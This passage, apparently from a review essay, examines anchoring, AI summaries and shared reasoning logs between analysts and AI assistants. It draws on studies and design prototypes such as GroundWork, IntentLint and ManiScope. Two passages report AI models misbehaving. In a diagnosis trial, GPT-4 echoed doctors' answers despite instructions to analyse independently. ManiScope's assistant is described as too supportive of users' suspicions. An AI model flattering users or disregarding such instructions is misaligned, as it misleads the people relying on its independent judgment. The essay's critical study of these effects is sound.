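Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters when people read an AI summary. They asked 278 people to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the product description first. One group then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four of the reviews, and the other group read the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited real summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

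People rated the product on a five-point scale after each stage. The table shows how far the summary moved ratings in its own direction. These figures are calculated from the study's statistical model for a person with an average earlier rating.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Favourable | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

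On average, the summary moved ratings by 0.89 points when it came first and 0.39 when it came second. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people were more likely to change their rating after reading the reviews than after reading the summary.

Some of this is sensible, because a person who has already read some reviews learns less from a summary of them. There was no correct rating, so the experiment can't show which order led to better judgments. The test of order measured how much people's ratings changed at each stage, not whether the two groups ended up with different opinions. The result supports the narrower claim that a summary has more influence on people who haven't yet seen the evidence.

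People were also poor judges of that influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28%. A team therefore can't find out by asking people whether its log anchors them. If the result carries over to logs, it would be better to show the source passage before the assistant's summary of it.

### Irrelevant numbers before and after the facts

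Summaries contain real information, so people have good reason to use them. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) instead gave people numbers they had no good reason to use, because the numbers were clearly too high or too low. They recruited 312 people and analysed the answers of 289. Each person estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. Some saw the misleading number before a passage of background information, and others saw it afterwards.

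The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. If the anchor is 100 and the true value is 50, an estimate of 70 scores 30/50, or 0.6. Lower scores mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. Anchoring was therefore stronger when the anchor came first, even though an anchor shown after the background was the last thing people saw before answering.

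The study reports the size of this difference as d = 0.52, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. But its reported averages and spreads imply a d of about 0.79, and its significance test implies about 0.76. The direction of the result is not in doubt, but the size matters because Wu and colleagues had predicted a d between 0.35 and 0.55 from their theory. They present 0.52 as confirmation, whereas both recalculated figures are above that range.

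In a second experiment, with 175 people, the order mattered more when people had to remember a six-digit number than a two-digit one. This fits with the effect of time pressure on the pathologists. An analyst who fills in a log between meetings may therefore be more prone to anchoring than one with a free afternoon.

### The claim that anchoring is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also present three theorems about language models and conclude that order effects and anchoring are mathematically necessary. Most language models process each word using only that word and the words before it. The researchers argue that this always gives early information an advantage.

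The proofs don't establish that much. The first one treats any effect of order on the output as a bias towards early information, so even a model that favoured the last item would count as having that bias. The proof also assumes that earlier words always receive more attention, which is the weight a model gives to one word while processing another. That isn't always true. If the second and third words of a three-word text both give nine-tenths of their attention to the second word, the second word receives 1.8 units in total and the first receives at most 1.2.

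The second theorem sets a minimum for how much an anchor must affect the answer. The researchers put that minimum at 3.2 nats for a typical model (a nat is a unit of information). A yes-or-no answer can carry at most about 0.7 nats, so their formula can't give a minimum that holds in general.

Earlier text can also push later judgments away from it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 different orders. The model accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, so on average it leaned away from its previous verdict. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews research in which people sometimes give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to the latest.

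The third theorem shows that removing order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order takes a huge number of runs when there are many items. But the port log's four entries can appear in only 24 orders, and a random sample of orders would often be good enough. If the team is concerned about the analyst's 90% for A1, it can leave that figure out of what the assistant reads.

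### First answers that don't protect people

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that making the analyst judge first can fail to offset any extra influence of early output. In its experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters, with an AI that was right about 71% of the time.

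One group saw the AI's choice and an ordinary explanation of it before answering. Another group chose first and, if their choice differed from the AI's, then read an argument for the AI's choice over their own. When the AI was wrong, the first group gave the AI's answer 58% of the time and the second group 59%. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 58% and 57%.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, and may cancel the benefit of judging first. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no group chose first and then read an ordinary explanation. The 58% and 59% figures overstate the AI's influence, because the researchers made its wrong answers match common human mistakes, and some people would have chosen them anyway.

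The experiment by Bo and colleagues points the same way, since people there often followed bad advice even after committing to an answer.

Judging first can also anchor people too strongly to their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and rightly kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

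*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a different result from a small comparison of doctors. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence ended up agreeing strongly with the AI, while those who used it throughout agreed with it less and were just as accurate. But the first group was five specialists and the second was three specialists and three trainees, so the difference may have more to do with who the doctors were than with when they saw the AI's evidence.

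### The costs of making people commit

Requiring analysts to record their own answer before they see the assistant's is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

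Buçinca and colleagues review research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it than when the advice and its explanation appeared straight away. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

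Forcing also takes longer, and the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the most frustrating to use. People tend to dislike getting advice after they have made up their minds. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the same kind of explanation before choosing, although they were just as accurate.

In an office, an analyst in a hurry could type 50% just to unlock the assistant's entries, which would defeat the purpose of judging first. RAND found that many intelligence analysts already regard structured techniques as too slow. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the AI's panel stays closed until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. Evidence is harder to fake than a number, but the paper leaves open whether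 this requirement would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make accountants more confident in a mistaken first answer.

### Three orders for writing a log

A team that shares a log with an assistant has three main ways to write it. The assistant can draft the log for the analyst to edit, the analyst can draft it for the assistant to challenge, or both can write separate drafts and merge them.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of the first two. Seventy American doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. The researchers randomly assigned some to see the AI's analysis first and others to give their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, compared with 75% for answers without AI. The three-point gap between the groups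 could be due to chance.

The AI-first group did score about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. It was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though that difference could be due to chance too. So the trial doesn't support a general rule that the person should go first. One reason may be that this AI was good, since it scored at least as well alone as the doctors did with its help. Seeing a weaker assistant's answer first could do more harm.

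The trial also found signs of anchoring in the AI. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, says that doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely 3% of the time.

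The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently, but these evidently weren't enough to keep the doctor's answers from influencing it. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because doctors who saw the AI's list first may have deliberately added different ideas. A cleaner test would give the AI the same cases with and without the doctor's answers. Until someone runs that test, the result is one more reason to ask for the assistant's own view before showing it the log.

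How well an analyst corrects an assistant's draft depends on the kind of mistake it contains. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An analyst might likewise notice a wrong date in A2 but miss that the crane drivers belong to a different union.

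Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A log could let analysts flag a doubtful entry without having to write a replacement. That would probably catch more errors, but it would also leave more false alarms for someone to sort out.

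People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. Beck and colleagues also cite research finding that people who correct a machine's draft make more systematic errors than people who start from scratch, whose errors are more random. Two analysts who edit the same draft may therefore agree because they missed the same errors.

Berger and colleagues tested a version of the third order. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

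This method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain may come from the extra human judgment. The researchers calculated the results by combining answers from past experiments, not by having teams use the method. The method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

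| Order | Closest test and result | What a team has to infer for a log |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts and the analyst edits | Everett and colleagues: 85% with the AI first. Beck and colleagues: people caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. | Analysts check assumptions about the future much as people check diagnoses or figures, and may not notice missing entries. |
| The analyst drafts and the assistant challenges | Everett and colleagues: 82%, with signs that the AI copied the doctor's list. Buçinca and colleagues: overreliance as high as with ordinary explanations. | An assistant that reads a log repeats the analyst's assumptions, and its objections persuade the analyst even when they are wrong. |
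| Both draft separately and then merge | Berger and colleagues: 4.5 points better than advice, with extra people to break ties. | Merging two lists of assumptions works as well as settling a yes-or-no question. |

The last inference is the biggest. Suppose the port team's analyst and assistant draft separately, and the analyst puts A2 at 55% while the assistant puts it at 80%. If the analyst then merges the drafts, they will have judged A2, seen the AI's answer and judged again, with all the problems of that design. To copy the method that worked, the team would ask a colleague to look up past ballots and estimate A2 without seeing either figure. A small team could do this only for the entries that affect the forecast most.

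Separate drafts also produce entries that appear on only one list, such as a walkout by the crane drivers. There is no tie to break on these entries, because the other party gave no opinion. The merged log could keep each one until somebody has checked it, but none of these experiments tested how to handle them. The method also misses any mistake that appears in both drafts, because it accepts every answer on which the person and the AI agree.

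## Design studies and workplace reports of shared logs

A team may use its log for weeks after merging its drafts. Several research groups have built software in which people and an AI model work on one lasting record, and their studies are the closest evidence so far of what such long-term use is like. The studies mostly report how people used the software and what they thought of it. None measured whether people's conclusions became more accurate.

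### GroundWork's map of an argument

In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a program for people drawing a conclusion from a set of documents. In an ordinary chat, the reasoning is scattered over many messages, and the person and the model have to piece it together again whenever something changes. GroundWork stores the argument as a graph of boxes joined by labelled links, and the person and the model both work from it.

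The boxes follow a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into six parts. The table applies them to the port strike.

| Part | What it does | Port example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The port will reopen within 30 days. |
| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Both sides have announced an outline agreement. |
| Warrant | Explains why the evidence matters | Outline agreements usually lead to deals that members approve. |
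| Backing | Supports the warrant | The union's past ballot results |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Probably, and with only one berth working |
| Rebuttal | Says when the claim may fail | The crane drivers, who belong to another union, may walk out. |

Many of the assumptions in a log would be warrants, which people often leave unstated. The program allows only certain links between boxes. For example, backing can support a warrant but not a claim, so users cannot enter the union's past ballots as direct evidence that the port will reopen. A reader can also accept the outline agreement as a fact and still reject the warrant.

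The graph has two layers. To build the first, a language model reads the documents, sorts their contents into the six parts, and links each item to its source passage. This layer stays fixed, so several analysts can start from the same material and compare their conclusions. Each analyst then builds an argument in the second layer, using boxes from the first and adding new ones.

Every box in GroundWork stores its text, type, source and a status of confirmed, questioned or rejected, much as Lin and colleagues recommend. The boxes have no listed field for a probability, an owner or a review date. Each box also records whether it came from the documents or was added later, but this doesn't show whether a person or the model wrote it.

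### A model that can only propose changes

GroundWork defines 13 operations on the working argument, and only people can perform 12 of them. For example, they can add a box, link it to another, change its status or delete it. The model can only record a result, such as a suggested rebuttal, which stays outside the argument until a person accepts it with an operation called PROMOTE. If the port log had followed this rule, the assistant could have suggested A2, the assumption that members will approve the deal, but A2 would have become an entry only when the analyst accepted it.

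The model still has more influence than this rule suggests. It sorts the documents before the analyst starts work, and the program discards any passage in which the model finds no argument. The analyst can reject a box the model produced, but has to reread the documents to notice that one is missing.

When an analyst compares two claims, the model marks each item as supporting a claim, counting against it or neutral, and the program hides the neutral items. The model's new boxes stay out of the argument if the analyst does nothing, but its marks take effect unless the analyst overrides them.

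### Marking old results as stale

The model's summaries depend on entries that people keep changing. GroundWork marks a stored result as stale when a change makes it invalid. Suppose the port team's assistant has written a summary with a forecast of 58%, and the analyst then lowers A2 from 80% to 55%. A log with this feature would flag the summary as out of date until the assistant redid it. This is less disruptive than the editable interfaces in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, where changing an early assumption erased later edits.

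Analysts can also set evidence aside temporarily to see whether a claim holds without it. Vink and colleagues give the example of an imaginary lawyer defending the US Air Force, which had failed to report a man's criminal record to the FBI before he bought a rifle and carried out the Sutherland Springs shooting. When the lawyer sets aside everything from one inspector general's report, half of the evidence that the failure caused the deaths disappears. A count of supporting items would not have shown how much of the evidence came from one source.

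Results are marked stale only when someone edits the log. If branch meetings condemn the port deal on day 5 and nobody enters this in the log, every result will still look current. GroundWork assumes a fixed set of documents, and Vink and colleagues list changing evidence as a problem for future systems. A log for a question whose evidence may change therefore still needs review dates and someone to act on them.

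They also report that the graph has limited support for claims that hold only if another condition is met. The port log contains many such claims, because the members can't approve a deal that their leaders haven't signed.

### The rare-earth magnet question

In Vink and colleagues' intelligence example, an imaginary analyst considers whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth permanent magnets within five years. China dominates the supply of these powerful magnets. The analyst loads five public assessments, two from the Government Accountability Office and one each from the US Geological Survey, RAND and the Department of Energy, then writes two opposing judgments, that the country can close the gap in time and that it can't.

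GroundWork finds the relevant evidence and puts it in an ACH table, with the items that best separate the two judgments at the top. In this case, few items separate them. The reports describe low American production, dependence on China, too little refining capacity and some opportunities to build more. All of this could be true whether or not the gap closes by the deadline.

The analyst's main finding is that the reports show the country is vulnerable and has options, but do not show that new factories can open and reach full production within five years. The analyst records factory openings and full production as indicators to watch, and adds the qualifier that stockpiling magnets is only a short-term measure.

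This is a good use of a table, because an ordinary summary of the same reports could easily have led the analyst from a long list of weaknesses to a confident "no". The two judgments are opposites, so no item can make both more likely. An item that fits both equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst who began at 25% would still be at 25% after ten such items. The analyst should next find a base rate, such as how long other countries took to build similar industries.

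The evidence may not have been so neutral. A country with very little refining capacity seems less likely to close the gap in five years than a country with a lot, so low capacity should count at least slightly towards "can't". The result depends partly on how the model marked each item, and this example used two small models, Qwen 2.5 14B to sort the documents and GPT-5.1-nano for the conversation. An analyst should read the rows before concluding that the evidence is balanced. Vink and colleagues didn't give the same reports to an analyst without GroundWork, so we don't know whether that analyst would have missed the point.

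Their medical example has a known answer. A researcher claims that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment improves patients' outcomes. The program finds 16 items in favour and four against, but when the researcher colours the items by source, 12 of the 16 come from four studies of mice. The one large trial in patients found no added benefit. Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients on the combination and 36.0% of those on the existing treatment alone.

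The claim rested on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers stated. GroundWork displayed this assumption as a warrant and labelled it as inferred, so the researcher could question it directly and narrow the claim to mice. The example shows how a log can expose a key assumption. But Vink and colleagues chose a drug they knew had failed, so the example can't show that someone who didn't know of the failure would have thought to colour the items by source.

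### What four experts thought of it

Vink and colleagues then showed GroundWork to a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, a practising lawyer and an immunologist. Each joined a video call of about an hour, with an interview and a guided demonstration. None was an intelligence analyst, and they commented on an example instead of using the program for their own work.

All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own jobs but assembled them in different ways. The lawyer usually gets the claim first and then looks for legal material. The data analyst starts with very little and adds pieces until a picture appears. The executive works in both directions. A log that makes people fill in its columns from left to right would suit only some of them.

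The experts also noted that two items can support the same claim but deserve very different weight. To a lawyer, a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower court rulings. The immunologist gives little weight to papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and the data analyst worries about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. GroundWork links each item to its source but leaves the user to decide how much weight it deserves. Vink and colleagues suggest that a model could collect facts such as a source's date and authority, while the expert decides how much they matter.

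The experts objected most to the program where its fixed structure conflicted with their own habits. They were happy to let a model find, organise and summarise material, and the executive wanted it to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". But the data analyst said that sorting through documents was also a way of coming to understand them, and that handing this work over meant losing some control. The lawyer wanted to be free to "play around with things" without a model imposing a rigid method.

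Letting an assistant draft a log can leave analysts knowing less about the reports behind it. Someone who reads 20 reports to write ten assumptions learns things that aren't in the log, and an analyst who starts with the finished assumptions may not know them. A junior analyst may also never get practice at this work. Vink and colleagues propose that a program reveal or build the structure gradually, so that people still do the work they learn from.

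Four interviews can reveal problems like this but can't show how common they are. If a problem affects 30% of users, at least one of four randomly chosen users will have it 76% of the time. But if only half of all experts liked an idea, four randomly chosen experts would still all like it about 6% of the time. These four interviewees also came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may have been kinder than strangers.

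### What data analysts want on the record

GroundWork's users work alone, but *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) examines records that several people and an AI model share in a computational notebook, a document that combines code, results and written notes. The researchers collected 15 common problems from earlier research, such as someone overwriting a variable without telling anyone, and built a notebook that contained all of them. Five data analysts, aged 23 to 26, then worked through the notebook and discussed what would have helped.

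The analysts wanted the notebook to show:

- which code a person wrote and which the AI wrote
- what each person and the AI was trying to do, with stated aims kept apart from guesses about them
- the reasons for discretionary choices, such as how someone cleaned the data or defined a pattern
- how uncertain the AI's output was
- what to do next

The analysts wanted facts to come before anything the AI had inferred. One preferred the AI to ask about missing information instead of filling the gap itself. Another warned that "AI may assume humans always make the right decisions", whereas a colleague would often spot a mistake. Analysts can ask a colleague why a line of code is there, but they found it hard to get a useful answer from an AI. They also didn't want everything written down, and one complained of "reading tons of AI generation".

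Feng and colleagues then built IntentLint, which stores the team's expectations as rules. Each rule has a name, an author, a description, a severity level and a trigger that determines when it applies. IntentLint checks a user's request before the model writes any code, whereas AssumptionMiner lists assumptions beside code the model has already written. If someone asks for a correlation between "all the variables", for example, IntentLint warns that the phrase is ambiguous and suggests specific variables. It also proposes new rules, which a person can accept, edit or reject.

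The trigger would be a useful addition to an assumptions log, because people see the entries in most logs only when they open them. With a trigger on A2, anyone who asked the assistant for a reopening date would first see that nobody had checked how the union's members usually vote.

### Whether people filter what the model proposes

IntentLint and GroundWork both depend on people to reject bad suggestions, and IntentLint's user study gives some evidence of how people do this. Sixteen people with data analysis experience, recruited through a university, continued work in two prepared notebooks, using IntentLint for one and GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, for the other. They accepted 86 of the 157 rules that IntentLint proposed (55%).

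People accepted 55% of the proposed rules on average, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the proposals were useful. But some people accepted nearly everything because they saw no harm in keeping the rules as a safeguard. Others rejected rules that recorded a one-off decision, repeated a broader rule or would have restricted colleagues who were still exploring the data. The average therefore combines people who filtered carefully with people who barely filtered. To test whether asking for approval keeps out bad rules, researchers could include some among the proposals and measure how often people accept them.

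Participants in the study also edited their requests more often with IntentLint than with Copilot (75 times versus 40) and edited code directly less often (18 times versus 33). They reported thinking more carefully about their reasoning with IntentLint, and their overall workload didn't differ significantly between the two tools.

Ratings differed most on catching errors and conflicts before they reached the shared notebook, where the typical score was 7 out of 7 for IntentLint and 2 for Copilot. This is weaker evidence than it looks because IntentLint displays warnings about conflicts and the comparison system had no such feature, so people were partly confirming that the feature existed. Feng and colleagues had also designed the notebooks to contain the kinds of problem that IntentLint's standard rules cover. That is a sensible way to test whether a tool works as intended, but it provides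 little evidence about problems its designers didn't think of.

After fixing a conflict that IntentLint had found, one participant felt able to judge the AI's code "by just looking at these panels and warnings". The warnings weren't reliable enough for that. The model and human coders agreed on whether a rule should apply 86% of the time on average across the rules, and only 64% for one rule. Some warnings were also false alarms, for example when two unrelated pieces of code used the same variable name.

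Feng and colleagues state that they didn't test whether IntentLint improves analysis. Each participant worked alone for 20 minutes per notebook, with comments standing in for absent colleagues, so the study can't show what happens when a real team's rules become outdated or contradict each other.

### An assistant that investigates the user's hunches

The model has a more active part in *ManiScope* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that helps investors look for signs of market manipulation in cryptocurrency, such as one person secretly trading with themselves to make a coin look popular. The program records what users click on and the notes they write. A language model, GPT-5.5, infers from this record what the user suspects, runs further analyses and returns findings that support, refine or contradict the suspicion.

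In one case, the head of a blockchain security group suspected that coordinated trades had influenced the price of a coin called ACT. The model found a transfer he had overlooked between two accounts, which supported one of his suspicions. It also found that the price had risen only briefly around the suspicious trades, which weakened another. He concluded only that the coin's ownership was suspiciously concentrated and that the evidence of an effect on its price was weak.

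Twelve people with cryptocurrency experience then assessed one coin with ManiScope and another with a version whose assistant only answered questions and followed requests. They rated both versions from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | ManiScope | Simpler assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding extra evidence | 6.17 | 5.08 | 0.043 |
| Organising evidence | 6.33 | 4.50 | 0.012 |
| Confidence supported by evidence | 6.00 | 4.83 | 0.019 |

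The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good. The questionnaire compared them on five points, and the table shows the three with significant differences. A strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of the three is that low. The ratings favour ManiScope on all five points, but with 12 people the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

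ManiScope's comparison is fairer than IntentLint's, because both versions had the same data, the same charts and an AI assistant. People felt more confident with ManiScope, but there was no correct answer to score, so we can't tell whether they had good reason to.

The model produced 26 hypotheses. Twenty were its reading of what the user already suspected, and six were new. Users judged that 25 of the 26 matched their analysis. This shows that the model understood its users, but a model that only repeated their suspicions would score just as well. The studied model also produced 293 findings, about 24 per person, or one every 74 seconds in a full 30-minute session. Some users complained of delays and irrelevant material.

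Several ManiScope users wanted the model to look harder for counter-evidence, other explanations and missing evidence, even though it already returned some contradicting findings. One wanted it to be "more critical rather than only supportive". Users also rated ManiScope highly, so people can like an assistant that gathers support for their ideas and still notice that it is too agreeable.

ManiScope's model starts from the user's notes and clicks, so it has little chance to reach an independent view. A team could respond by having the assistant argue against each important entry as a separate task. It could also copy Volvo's system for investigating truck failures, which reveals the suspected cause to only one of several AI sessions. Wen and colleagues' study can't show whether either change would improve people's conclusions.

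### The record as the main product

Some intelligence practitioners want to make the record of reasoning more important than the finished report. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who are building such a system, argues that a report leaves out the most useful parts of an analyst's work, such as the other explanations considered and the doubts about sources. It proposes that analysts record each judgment as structured data when they make it, so that customers can search the record or query it through a chat program without waiting for a report to be published.

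They don't want AI to make the judgments, because they don't trust a model's account of its reasoning to show why it reached a conclusion. The tests of models' written reasoning are consistent with this concern. In their system, software handles the large volume of material, and analysts accept, challenge or add to what it flags.

They also write that the record "does not inherently make analysts more accurate", but that it lets a team measure accuracy and trace a wrong forecast to a particular judgment. The article overstates how new this is, since forecasting tournaments have long scored people's predictions. Recording the reasons for each forecast as well as the number would still help explain why a forecast failed.

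Scoring works only if the log keeps each judgment as the analyst first made it. Suppose the analyst puts A2 at 80% on day 1, 55% on day 4 and 5% after angry branch meetings on day 15, and the members then reject the deal. The Brier scores are 0.64, 0.30 and 0.0025. If the log stores only the latest figure, the analyst looks almost perfect. An editable log therefore needs a permanent history, which the British guidance covers by recommending Git.

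The article says the proposal has no long track record. Another obstacle is RAND's doubt that senior officials would follow detailed reasoning. A chat program could give each official a short answer from the full record, but that answer would be another AI summary that somebody would have to check against the record.

### Practitioners' trials of AI-run techniques

A few practitioners have tried to get a model to carry out structured techniques itself. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk at a cybersecurity conference, Roberts (2025) describes three small programs, including the one he used for his Key Assumptions Check of the report on North Korean IT workers. He built them because he thinks the techniques are hard to learn, work best in teams and take too long.

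The slides show some of the assumptions that the model listed, such as that North Korean IT workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, and that companies based in China ship equipment for them. These read like the report's findings with "The document assumes that" added at the start. A key assumption behind the findings might be that two companies with the same address are working together. Listing findings as assumptions makes a log longer and gives an analyst the impression that someone has checked the report's assumptions.

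Roberts's program for ACH takes a question, such as who planted a backdoor in XZ, a widely used piece of software. The slides mention no other input. The model lists hypotheses, lists evidence for and against each one, and then scores them. If it invents evidence in the second step, it will count that evidence in the third, and the finished table will look as orderly as one based on real evidence. A safer version would take its evidence from documents the analyst supplies and link each row to a passage, as GroundWork does.

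His third program lists questions about an event. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, the questions were who carried out the attack, when it happened and why the hospital was a target. These are reasonable questions, but an analyst would need little help to think of them.

Roberts summed up his results with "Well it depends" and concluded that models can't replace analysts. He also argued that an AI system only has to be "better than the best available human". This is a fair point about a small team with nobody trained in these techniques, which may have to choose between a mediocre check and none. It would be a poor reason to replace a meeting of subject experts with the model's list.

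*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) started from a similar complaint. Dimyanoglu built a team of AI agents as a weekend project and answered the title question with "Apparently Not". One weekend project can't settle what AI models can do, and neither could a few successful examples. Trials like these are most useful for finding specific faults, such as findings listed as assumptions, which a larger study could then count.

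### Official rules on recording what AI contributed

Some American intelligence agency rules bear on shared logs, but they mainly concern finished reports. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, ODNI's December 2024 citation standard, which covers AI services, applies to "disseminated analytic products" and "covered analytic products". ODNI lists the standard under its directive on sourcing for disseminated products. The standard may therefore not apply to an internal log that an analyst shares with an assistant.

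More broadly, the U.S. Code requires intelligence agencies' AI policies to be consistent with ODNI's ethical principles for AI and with any principles the Director develops on matters such as documentation and auditing. An agency could cite this provision to require a record of who wrote each log entry, but the provision doesn't explicitly require one.

Responsibility is a separate question from citation. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) called for an update to Directive 203 to make clear who is responsible for the analysis. ODNI's amendments to the directive don't settle this.

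An opinion article in The Cipher Brief from May 2026 argues that analysts should record the data they gave an AI model, the prompts they used and why they chose that model, and that agencies should build these standards into their software. It acknowledges that ODNI's directive on AI has provisions meant to help, but says more work is needed. It also warns that analytic standards can turn into "a performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", which is a good reason to have software collect these details automatically.

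A team can record the history of an assumption without waiting for an official rule. In the port log, the history of A2 could read: "Suggested by the assistant on day 1, in answer to 'What are we assuming about the union?' Accepted by the analyst at 80% without a source. Lowered to 55% on day 4 after the analyst looked up past ballots." The software could add the model's name, the full prompt and the dates, so the analyst would only have to write the reason for the change.
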